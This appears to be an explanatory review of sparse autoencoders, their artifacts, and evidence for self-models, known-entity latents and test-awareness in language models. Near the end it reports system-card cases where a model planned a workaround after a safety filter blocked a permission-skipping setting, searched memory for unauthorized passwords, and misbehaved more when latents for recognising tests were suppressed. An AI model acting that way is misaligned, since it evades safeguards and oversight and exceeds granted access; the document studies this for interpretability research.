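# Sparse autoencoder artifacts and the search for self-models and self-monitoring in language models

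## How does a sparse autoencoder work, and what would it mean for one to find a self-model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, use SAEs to split a language model's activity into units that a person can label. Most labels name something in the text, such as Korean writing or Polish surnames. Some concern the model itself, including its identity as an AI, whether it can recall a fact, and its claims to have or lack experience.

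Those labels seem to offer evidence about a self-model (the model's representation of itself) that doesn't rely on the model's own answers to questions. But the labels also depend on how training shaped the SAE's units and on the procedure used to label them. Telling these influences apart requires some knowledge of how SAEs and the labeling procedure work.

### Tokens, the residual stream and directions

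A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies the vector, and the model uses the final version to compute a score for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of neurons) transform the vector at each position separately.

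Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream, and whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. So if an early layer detected that the model had failed to recall a name, and a later layer used that signal to make the model decline to answer, the signal would have to travel through the residual stream. That makes the stream a sensible place to look for self-monitoring.

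The individual coordinates of the stream mean nothing in particular. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and the usual working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. (Many papers also use "feature" for a unit of the SAE. "Latent" is the clearer word for that, since a latent may or may not match anything that the model represents.)

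### Superposition

Neurons make poor units of analysis because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

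*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the errors this arrangement causes. Neighbouring directions lie 72° apart, so if two neighbours are both present at strength 1, reading off either gives 1.31. If the two features aren't neighbours, their directions lie 144° apart and the reading drops to 0.19. These errors are tolerable as long as few features occur together.

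*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that bears on whether monitoring could go unnoticed. Two features share one dimension, and the network stores the first minus the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both occur, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can therefore score badly on a feature that nonlinear layers could read almost perfectly.

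### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) takes this basic form from Bricken and colleagues. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. Each column of D is the direction that the corresponding latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4.

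Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of all the latent activations, weighted by λ. This penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and the average number that remain active per token is the SAE's L0. A low L0 makes the code easier to read but the reconstruction worse.

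The penalty also shrinks the activations that stay nonzero. Two popular variants avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so L0 is k. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which every latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through unchanged, and the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their strengths. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. In both variants, a faint signal becomes exactly zero if it falls below the threshold or if k other latents are stronger on that token, so a silent latent doesn't prove that its direction is missing from the activation.

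For self-models, what the SAE's loss omits matters more than what it includes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure in the model is a separate matter. Bricken and colleagues note that training does not account for how a direction affects the model's output. They worried that a stronger method of dictionary learning might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access, and chose the SAE partly because its encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. A direction can therefore end up in the dictionary because it helps rebuild activations, whether or not any later layer uses it.

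### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two-part design but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. An SAE latent stands for some content that is present at one place in the network. A transcoder latent stands for a step: when the input contains this pattern, the layer adds that direction. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the meaning of a transcoder latent as "there is computation in the MLP related to" some concept, which is a modest claim but a claim about computation.

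Transcoders help researchers look for a self-monitoring circuit mainly by making the connections between latents easier to trace. The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to another in a later layer, at the same token, is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, a researcher has to measure such a link separately for each input.

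Transcoders don't seem to be less interpretable than SAEs. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 latents of each type without knowing which was which, they found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions matched those vectors 52.6% better than the SAE's did, by average cosine similarity. This test favors the transcoder because the layer it imitated already had the sparse form that transcoders assume, which an ordinary MLP layer may not have.

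### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent is a row of one matrix and a column of another, and it has no label. To give it a top-context label, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. For *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent under study from its 20 most activating contexts.

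*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scores such labels by how well they predict when a latent will activate. A judge model receives the label and 14 passages in shuffled order, ten chosen at random and four that activate the latent, and predicts which ones activate it. Scores of this kind are informative. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), real labels had a median score of 0.74 on a similar test, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels and 0.54 for the latents of an untrained SAE.

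Tests of a latent's description can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every use of "stop" still scored well. This can happen because random passages include few examples that fit the description but don't activate the unit. A latent that fires on the stock phrase "as an AI language model" could similarly pass under the label "the model reflecting on its own nature", because random web text contains almost no passages that fit the label but lack the phrase.

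Labels also describe a latent's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked people to pick out the one passage in a set that did not belong with a latent, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time on average across 56 latents, and 78% of the time on the passages with the strongest activations. A label based on the top 20 contexts may not fit the weaker activations, though these clearly aren't noise.

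### Steering and ablation

A latent's label describes when it fires. To learn what the latent does, researchers use steering or ablation. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the latent's decoder direction in the activations while the model generates text. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which removes its contribution.

One detail decides what an ablation measures. If the researcher feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, everything that the SAE failed to rebuild disappears along with the latent. The cleaner edit changes the original activation only by the decoded difference:

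x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited code, and the reconstruction error does not change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) edits transcoder latents in the same way, by adding the decoded change to the output of the MLP layer.

Evidence from the inputs that activate a latent often conflicts with evidence from its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a description has to cover both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored the latents of two Gemma 2 models on both and found high input scores mainly in early layers and high output scores in later ones. A latent with a clear label about AI identity may therefore have little effect on what the model says. The effect can also change with steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer"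 produced a qualitatively different kind of text at higher strengths.

An intervention can have a clean effect on a model's answer without revealing the mechanism the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and co-workers, in which an edit changed the answer through a pathway that was dormant until the edit activated it. Ablation can also miss a pathway that the model does use, because removing it changes nothing if another pathway carries the same information.

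### Three things that a "self" label can mean

Suppose a labelling program returns "AI describing itself". Quite different facts about the model could lie behind those words.

The latent may respond to text about selves or AI in general, such as a novel in which a robot asks whether it is alive. Language models train on a great deal of such fiction, so a representation of this theme is no more surprising than a representation of another fictional theme, such as whaling.

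A self-referential latent fires when the text or the model's state concerns the model itself. For example, it would fire when a user asks the assistant who made it, but not when the user asks who made a rival chatbot. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that some latents of Claude 3 Sonnet fire when a user asks the model about itself, but contrasts like the rival chatbot are needed to show that such a latent responds to this model specifically rather than to chatbots in general.

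A metacognitive latent tracks the state of the model's own processing. For example, one might fire when the model fails to retrieve the fact that a question calls for. The text needn't contain the word "I" or mention AI. It might be a question about the mayor of a small town, and a labeller who saw the top contexts would probably write "local politics" or "obscure places". Searching a dictionary's labels for "self" and "AI" will therefore tend to miss metacognitive latents, and most of the latents it does find may track topics such as robots, which have nothing to do with metacognition.

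The SAE can't distinguish these cases. Its encoder receives one vector from one position, and its loss doesn't depend on whether a direction arose because the text mentions doubt or because recall failed. Only the model's behaviour across well-chosen inputs can separate the two. Those inputs are hard to choose because models tend not to recall obscure names, so a latent for obscurity and a latent for failed recall will fire on nearly the same questions. The test has to use obscure names that the model does know, or famous ones on which it fails.

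Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which can be illustrated with failed recall. The weakest claim is that some decoder can predict from the activations that recall has failed, and the second is that it can do so accurately. The third is that the dictionary has found the model's own direction for this state. The fourth, which concerns the dictionary as a whole, is that the model behaves as usual when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the pathway in question, for instance by making the model decline to answer. The strongest is that the account predicts the results of new experiments. A latent that correlates with failed recall supports only the weakest claim, while a claim to have found a self-monitoring circuit, in which connected components detect something about the model's processing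 and alter its behaviour accordingly, belongs near the top of the scale.

### Why consciousness researchers look for monitoring

Self-monitoring is central to several theories of consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and that this model is why we believe we are aware. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicator properties from these and other theories. The list includes metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise, and a model of the system's current attention that helps control that attention.

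Both are claims about what a system computes. A language model that learned from human writing will talk fluently about inner experience whether or not it monitors anything, so such talk is weak evidence. A latent that represents the theme of machine consciousness is hardly better. A metacognitive latent with the right connections would be stronger evidence, but only for someone who gives these theories some credence and accepts, as Butlin, Long and colleagues do as a working hypothesis, that the right computation could be enough for consciousness.

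### False self-models and hidden monitoring

A search for self-models in an SAE's dictionary can turn up a latent that looks like a self-model when the language model has none. The latent may be a product of the text used to train the SAE, or someone may have labeled a latent for a stock phrase as self-knowledge. A wider dictionary may also replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), which increases the number of self-related latents even though the language model hasn't changed.

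The model may also monitor itself without any latent showing it. The signal may be too faint to pass the threshold, or it may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. A general latent may fail to fire on cases that a more specific one has taken over (feature absorption). Or a working latent may exist but have a label, such as "obscure places", that hides its role in self-monitoring.

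A researcher who accepts only latents whose ablation changes behaviour will discard many false self-models, but will also discard a real monitoring signal that has a backup pathway. It is hard to say how common it is to accept a false self-model or miss a real signal, because researchers have mostly measured these artifacts on other concepts, such as the first letter of a word. The same artifacts can affect a latent for failed recall, since its training objective is the same as that of a latent for "starts with S", but only measurements on self-related latents can show how often this happens.

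## Which self-related features have been reported, and on what evidence?

The best-known self-related latents come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and each SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

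### Robots, ghosts and the assistant in Claude 3 Sonnet

To find latents connected with the model itself, the researchers asked Claude questions about itself and noted which latents fired most strongly. They dropped any latent that also fired on a similarly formatted question about the weather. The remaining latents concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits.

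The weather question rules out latents that respond to the chat format or to questions in general, but not latents for AI as a topic, because it isn't about AI. A latent for fictional robots would pass the filter as easily as one for Claude. The published descriptions, most of which Claude wrote, also suggest that the latents represent the general topic. An appendix lists six latents under "Representations of Self", including one for ghosts, one for inanimate objects that lack sentience and one for "Limitations of ChatGPT and other large language models". None of the six descriptions mentions Claude. The experiment shows that questions about Claude activate representations of AI and of minds in general, but not that any of these latents is self-referential.

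The evidence for a self-related feature is stronger for one latent, which fires on a wide range of prompts in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format that Claude uses in conversation. In ordinary text, it fires on dialogue, such as interviews and the lines of video game characters. When the researchers clamped it to minus two times its maximum, Claude dropped its assistant persona and answered in a more human-like way. They speculate that the latent is important for representing that persona.

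This result is hard to interpret. The researchers set the latent to a negative value, which it never takes on its own because the encoder's ReLU outputs only zero or positive numbers. A latent that only marks dialogue with an assistant could also produce the effect, since a model that no longer represents the text as such a dialogue would be unlikely to write like an assistant. At most, the latent represents the assistant's role, which any chatbot could fill.

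Templeton and colleagues caution that a latent for consciousness can fire without the model being conscious, and they suggest mundane uses for such latents. For example, Claude might use latents for emotions when it tells a user that it has no emotions. Their dictionaries also contain latents for deception, a kind of latent that researchers have since connected with models' claims to experience. In the abstract of the version they reposted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous way to judge whether their latents capture the model's computations.

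Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, later described the self-representation more confidently in Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, an article about Claude 4. He said that the model's representation of itself is "drawing from sci-fi archetypes" and that the model associates the assistant character with robots, science-fiction films and news articles about ChatGPT. The article describes no experiment supporting these claims, but they are consistent with the latents from 2024.

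If Batson is right, Claude may still have a self-model, though it would be built from stories and so be a poor guide to how Claude works. Batson also describes the model as a simulator that writes an assistant character. On that view, a latent for the assistant represents the character, and the network that writes the character might have no representation of itself.

### Known and unknown names

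*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports latents in Gemma 2 models that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. These latents don't concern AI, but they are the best candidates for metacognitive latents apart from "gate" latents, which researchers have connected with models' reports about their own altered activations.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

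s = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the fraction of names in a group on which the latent fires. They reversed the sign for known-name latents. They computed the score separately for the four types of name, kept each latent's lowest score, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. This procedure favours latents that work for songs as well as for basketball players. The unknown-name latent selected this way in the 2-billion-parameter model fires on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and also on "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

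The researchers next steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost every time. In a separate example, it also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

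A possible mechanism involves attention heads that normally move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced these heads' attention to the name. It also slightly shifted the model's answer to the question "Are you sure you know the movie…?", but the unsteered model already leaned towards "yes" for unknown names.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents may reflect a form of self-knowledge, perhaps one limited to recalling facts. Their definition of "known" supports this reading because it depends on what the model got right, not on how famous the name is. But the latents could still be tracking how obscure a name is, and an invented name such as *Michael Joordan* can look odd from its spelling alone.

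*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) measured how well spelling alone separates real names from invented ones. Classifiers that saw only the text of a name reached an AUROC of up to 0.786. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the activations of four language models reached 0.859 to 0.934, so the activations contained information beyond the spelling. Even a perfect score would not demonstrate metacognition, because a model may represent that something exists without having any usable facts about it.

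Another latent that Ferrando and colleagues found comes closer to tracking the model's own uncertainty. They examined activations in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model just before it began answering questions. The best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It activates most strongly on news sentences in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation or the police haven't disclosed a man's condition. A labeller who saw only those sentences would conclude that it represents the topic of undisclosed information. The model may have reused a representation of that topic to track gaps in its knowledge, or questions about obscure subjects may resemble such text.

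### A re-test in a larger model

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) reported a re-test on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best single latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for logistic regression on the activations and 0.859 for a direction computed from the difference between the two groups' average activations.

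Vicentino calls the latent statistically indistinguishable from these simpler methods, but the 95% intervals are 0.731 to 0.898 for the latent and 0.823 to 0.941 for logistic regression, so a real gap of several points remains possible. Both simpler methods find the signal without using an SAE, so it is present in Qwen's activations and is not an artifact of the SAE's training. This doesn't show what the signal represents.

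Steering with a single latent had no effect on refusal calibration, meaning how well the model's refusals match what it doesn't know. Ablating the top 200 latents together changed it by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than ablating random sets of 200. But Vicentino had Claude judge the answers and found that the ablation had made the model invent more. On questions about known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%.

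Before the ablation, the model answered 8% of the questions about "known" names correctly and 62% incorrectly, so it had little knowledge of those names in the ordinary sense. In this test, at least, the latent seems to track name recognition better than the ability to answer correctly.

### Steering at values that the latents normally take

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) helps explain why steering worked so well in the original study. Che and Li tested the same latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and first confirmed the main findings. On new names, the known-name latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name latent 0.745. Steering with the unknown-name latent raised how often the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

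The original steering added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which pushed the latent far beyond any value it took on ordinary prompts. Che and Li instead set the unknown-name latent near the top of its normal range, at the last token of the name. The rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). When they set the latent at the same token to the extreme value reached in the original steering, the rate rose by 12 points.

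They also swapped latent values between matched questions. Gemma declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often when a question concerned an unknown name. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from an unknown-name question into its known-name match reproduced 12% of that difference, roughly 3 points. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. For the known-name latent, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

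Another of their tests used a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name in the question raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the known-name latent's value recovered none of it. The vector therefore contains the information that lets Gemma recall the facts, but this latent doesn't carry it.

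A model can use the distinction between known and unknown names even when the latent for it has a weak effect. Che and Li repeated the swaps with a direction computed from the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. Replacing the unknown names' values along that direction with those of known names removed 61% of Gemma's tendency to decline more often on unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same swap removed only 7% of this tendency, but giving known names the values of unknown names reproduced 89% of it, which could happen if other components carry the same information. The published Gemma latent may therefore capture only a small part of the signal.

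Some models seem to detect fake entities but make little use of that signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates fake from real entities. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", a country that doesn't exist, the model predicted it would repeat the fragment "Nor". Removing the direction barely changed that prediction, and the direction made refusal words less likely.

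*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) started from refusals instead of names and ran into a different problem. It decomposed the refusal direction of Qwen3-1.7B with an SAE of 32,768 latents. The latents it found were for stock openings, apologies, formal language and hedges, which all concern how the model words a refusal. A search for latents connected with wrong answers found one for the Nobel Prize and another for phrases that begin with "In" and a date.

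This work supports the modest metacognitive claim that the known- and unknown-name latents track something related to whether the model can recall facts. The simpler methods show that this signal is not an artifact of the SAE. The evidence that models rely on these particular latents when they decline to answer is much weaker than the original steering results suggested.

### Awareness of being tested

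Several of Anthropic's system cards, which describe the developer's tests of a new model, use SAEs to study whether a model represents that it is in a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early snapshot from post-training (the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the final model. The researchers looked for latents whose activity had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The top-ten lists included latents labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". They also included latents for colons in data files and for programming languages, so the researchers had to pick out the ones that seemed relevant.

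They then inhibited these four latents and six others, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream", along with four directions computed from contrasting prompts. Without steering, Claude remarked on more than 80% of 100 tempting prompts that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of these latents or directions made such remarks less common, and inhibiting some of them also made Claude misbehave, on at most 8% to 9% of prompts. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour.

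The random-latent control shows that not every disturbance of this size has these effects. But Anthropic tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text, so the results may not show what the latents do at their normal values. The labels also describe the prompt rather than the model, and Claude could represent that an email thread is fabricated without representing that Claude itself is being tested. The evidence supports a representation of artificial or fictional text that affects Claude's behaviour, but it does not show that the latents are self-referential.

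The same comparison produced a latent labelled "AI self-reflection". Between the two snapshots, its activity on questions meant to elicit opinions fell more than any other latent's. Anthropic suggests that post-training may have made Claude less inclined to reflect on itself when asked. A latent for a reflective style of chatbot talk would show the same fall, so the result doesn't establish self-reference either.

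To measure whether Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was aware of being tested, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language, and probes built from contrasting prompts. It did not use SAE latents. After the researchers removed scenarios that mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this awareness, in most cases without expressing it in words. This is evidence that something in the activations tracks the test, but it doesn't show that an SAE dictionary contains a latent for it.

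### Latents that fire while a model breaks a rule

The Mythos Preview card uses SAE latents to examine the model's misconduct. In one episode, the model tried to write a setting that would skip permission checks, and a safety filter blocked it. A "policy violation" latent fired when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it acknowledged the block. The model then planned a workaround in a code comment. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote, although the comment mentioned neither.

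Because the text didn't name the concepts, these latents must respond to more than keywords, but they could still be responding to the kind of code on the page. If they also fired when the model read the same lines in a human programmer's file, they would represent sneaky workarounds in general. Only a comparison of this kind could show that they are self-referential. Anthropic concludes that the latents track whether a check is being circumvented, not a belief that doing so is wrong.

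A steering experiment used another episode, in which the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords and keys it had no permission to use. Moderately amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" latent often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse, as a monitoring signal that detects risk and triggers refusal would. Suppressing such a signal should have made the search more likely, but suppressing the latent made the model ignore that option and do the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. If so, part of its effect could come from something like monitoring, but the experiment can't separate that part from the effect of representing the action itself.

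## Can a dictionary contain self-related latents that reflect its training text and not the model's computation?

Many of the labels on published self-related latents describe kinds of text, such as ghost stories, fictional content or machine-generated writing. One would expect this because an SAE is trained on activations, which depend on both what the model computes and the text it processes. A latent can enter the dictionary because a pattern is common in the text, even if the model does little with that pattern.

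### What the objective rewards

Suppose that a direction is present with strength a on a share p of the training tokens, and that no existing latent rebuilds it. A new latent for this direction can lower the average loss by at most

p(a − λ/2)²

where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty and a is larger than λ/2. The share p comes from the text, and a is the size of the direction in the activations. Neither depends on what later layers do with the direction. If a phrase becomes ten times as common in the training text, a latent for it becomes worth ten times as much.

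The sparsity penalty also favours fixed wording over the more varied behaviour that accompanies it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model of reasoning text. One part of the activation represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and always lies along the same direction. The other part represents the reasoning and is spread over many directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. Even if the dictionary has a latent for every direction, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each coordinate and sets the small ones to zero.

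For example, suppose the cue and the rest each have size 1, the rest is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.5. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25, so nearly all of them become zero. The bound proved by Ma and colleagues implies that the code keeps less than 1.5% of their combined squared size. A model's descriptions of itself may well have this structure, with a few stock phrases and a lot of variation around them. But the proof covers an idealised code and doesn't account for how an SAE trains.

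*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly explains other oddities of SAEs, including splitting and absorption, as consequences of conditions it derives for any optimal dictionary. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the tests cover only pairs and subsets of latents. Still, the results are a reason to check whether the SAE's training objective would have produced a given pattern anyway.

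### SAEs trained on random networks

Removing what the language model has learned is one way to see how much of a dictionary comes from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models from before the first step of training.

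SAEs were fitted to trained and random versions of each model, and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. Llama then used only the label to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in a passage. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks did worse in the smallest ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the activations did not identify the word.

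The labels from the random networks can sound abstract. One latent's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Extrapolating from latents like this one, an SAE trained on a random network could also have a latent for the token "AI", and a labeller could describe it as an artificial agent's sense of identity. That label would be wrong, because a network with random weights has no self-model.

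Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, because most of their latents fired on one word or a few. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. So the random-network result casts most doubt on self-related latents that depend on a single word. It casts less doubt on a latent that responds to the same idea in many wordings, although such a latent may still represent AI as a topic.

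### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents to three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder directions. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

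The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones on every measure. Their label accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. Their accuracy at recognising a concept, such as a news topic, from one latent was 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

The SAEs are less random than these figures suggest. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any target, so an SAE can still learn a lot within the limit. The fully fixed decoders are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on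 the editing test.

In an SAE with fixed random decoder directions, the best single latent still recognised concepts with an accuracy of 0.70, as good as an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. Searches for a self-model usually contrast two sets of prompts and keep the latents that differ most, so they will nearly always return something. A useful control would be to run the same search on a partly random SAE and see whether its best "self" latent separates the prompts equally well.

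Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial ones from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but the closely related BatchTopK recovered only three. The artificial features were uncorrelated, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the results show that an SAE can rebuild activations well with a dictionary that misses most of the true directions. Such an SAE would more easily miss a rare signal for failed recall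 than a common phrase about AI.

### Which latents reappear with a different seed

An SAE starts from random weights set by a seed. If training only uncovered the model's features, the seed wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

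Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, they shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

A good label didn't guarantee that a latent would reappear in the other SAE. One latent was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865, but its closest partner fired on short fragments inside longer words.

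The type of SAE makes a large difference to how well SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with the older ReLU and sparsity penalty, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs found that more than 90% of latents were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust, though it compared only two seeds.

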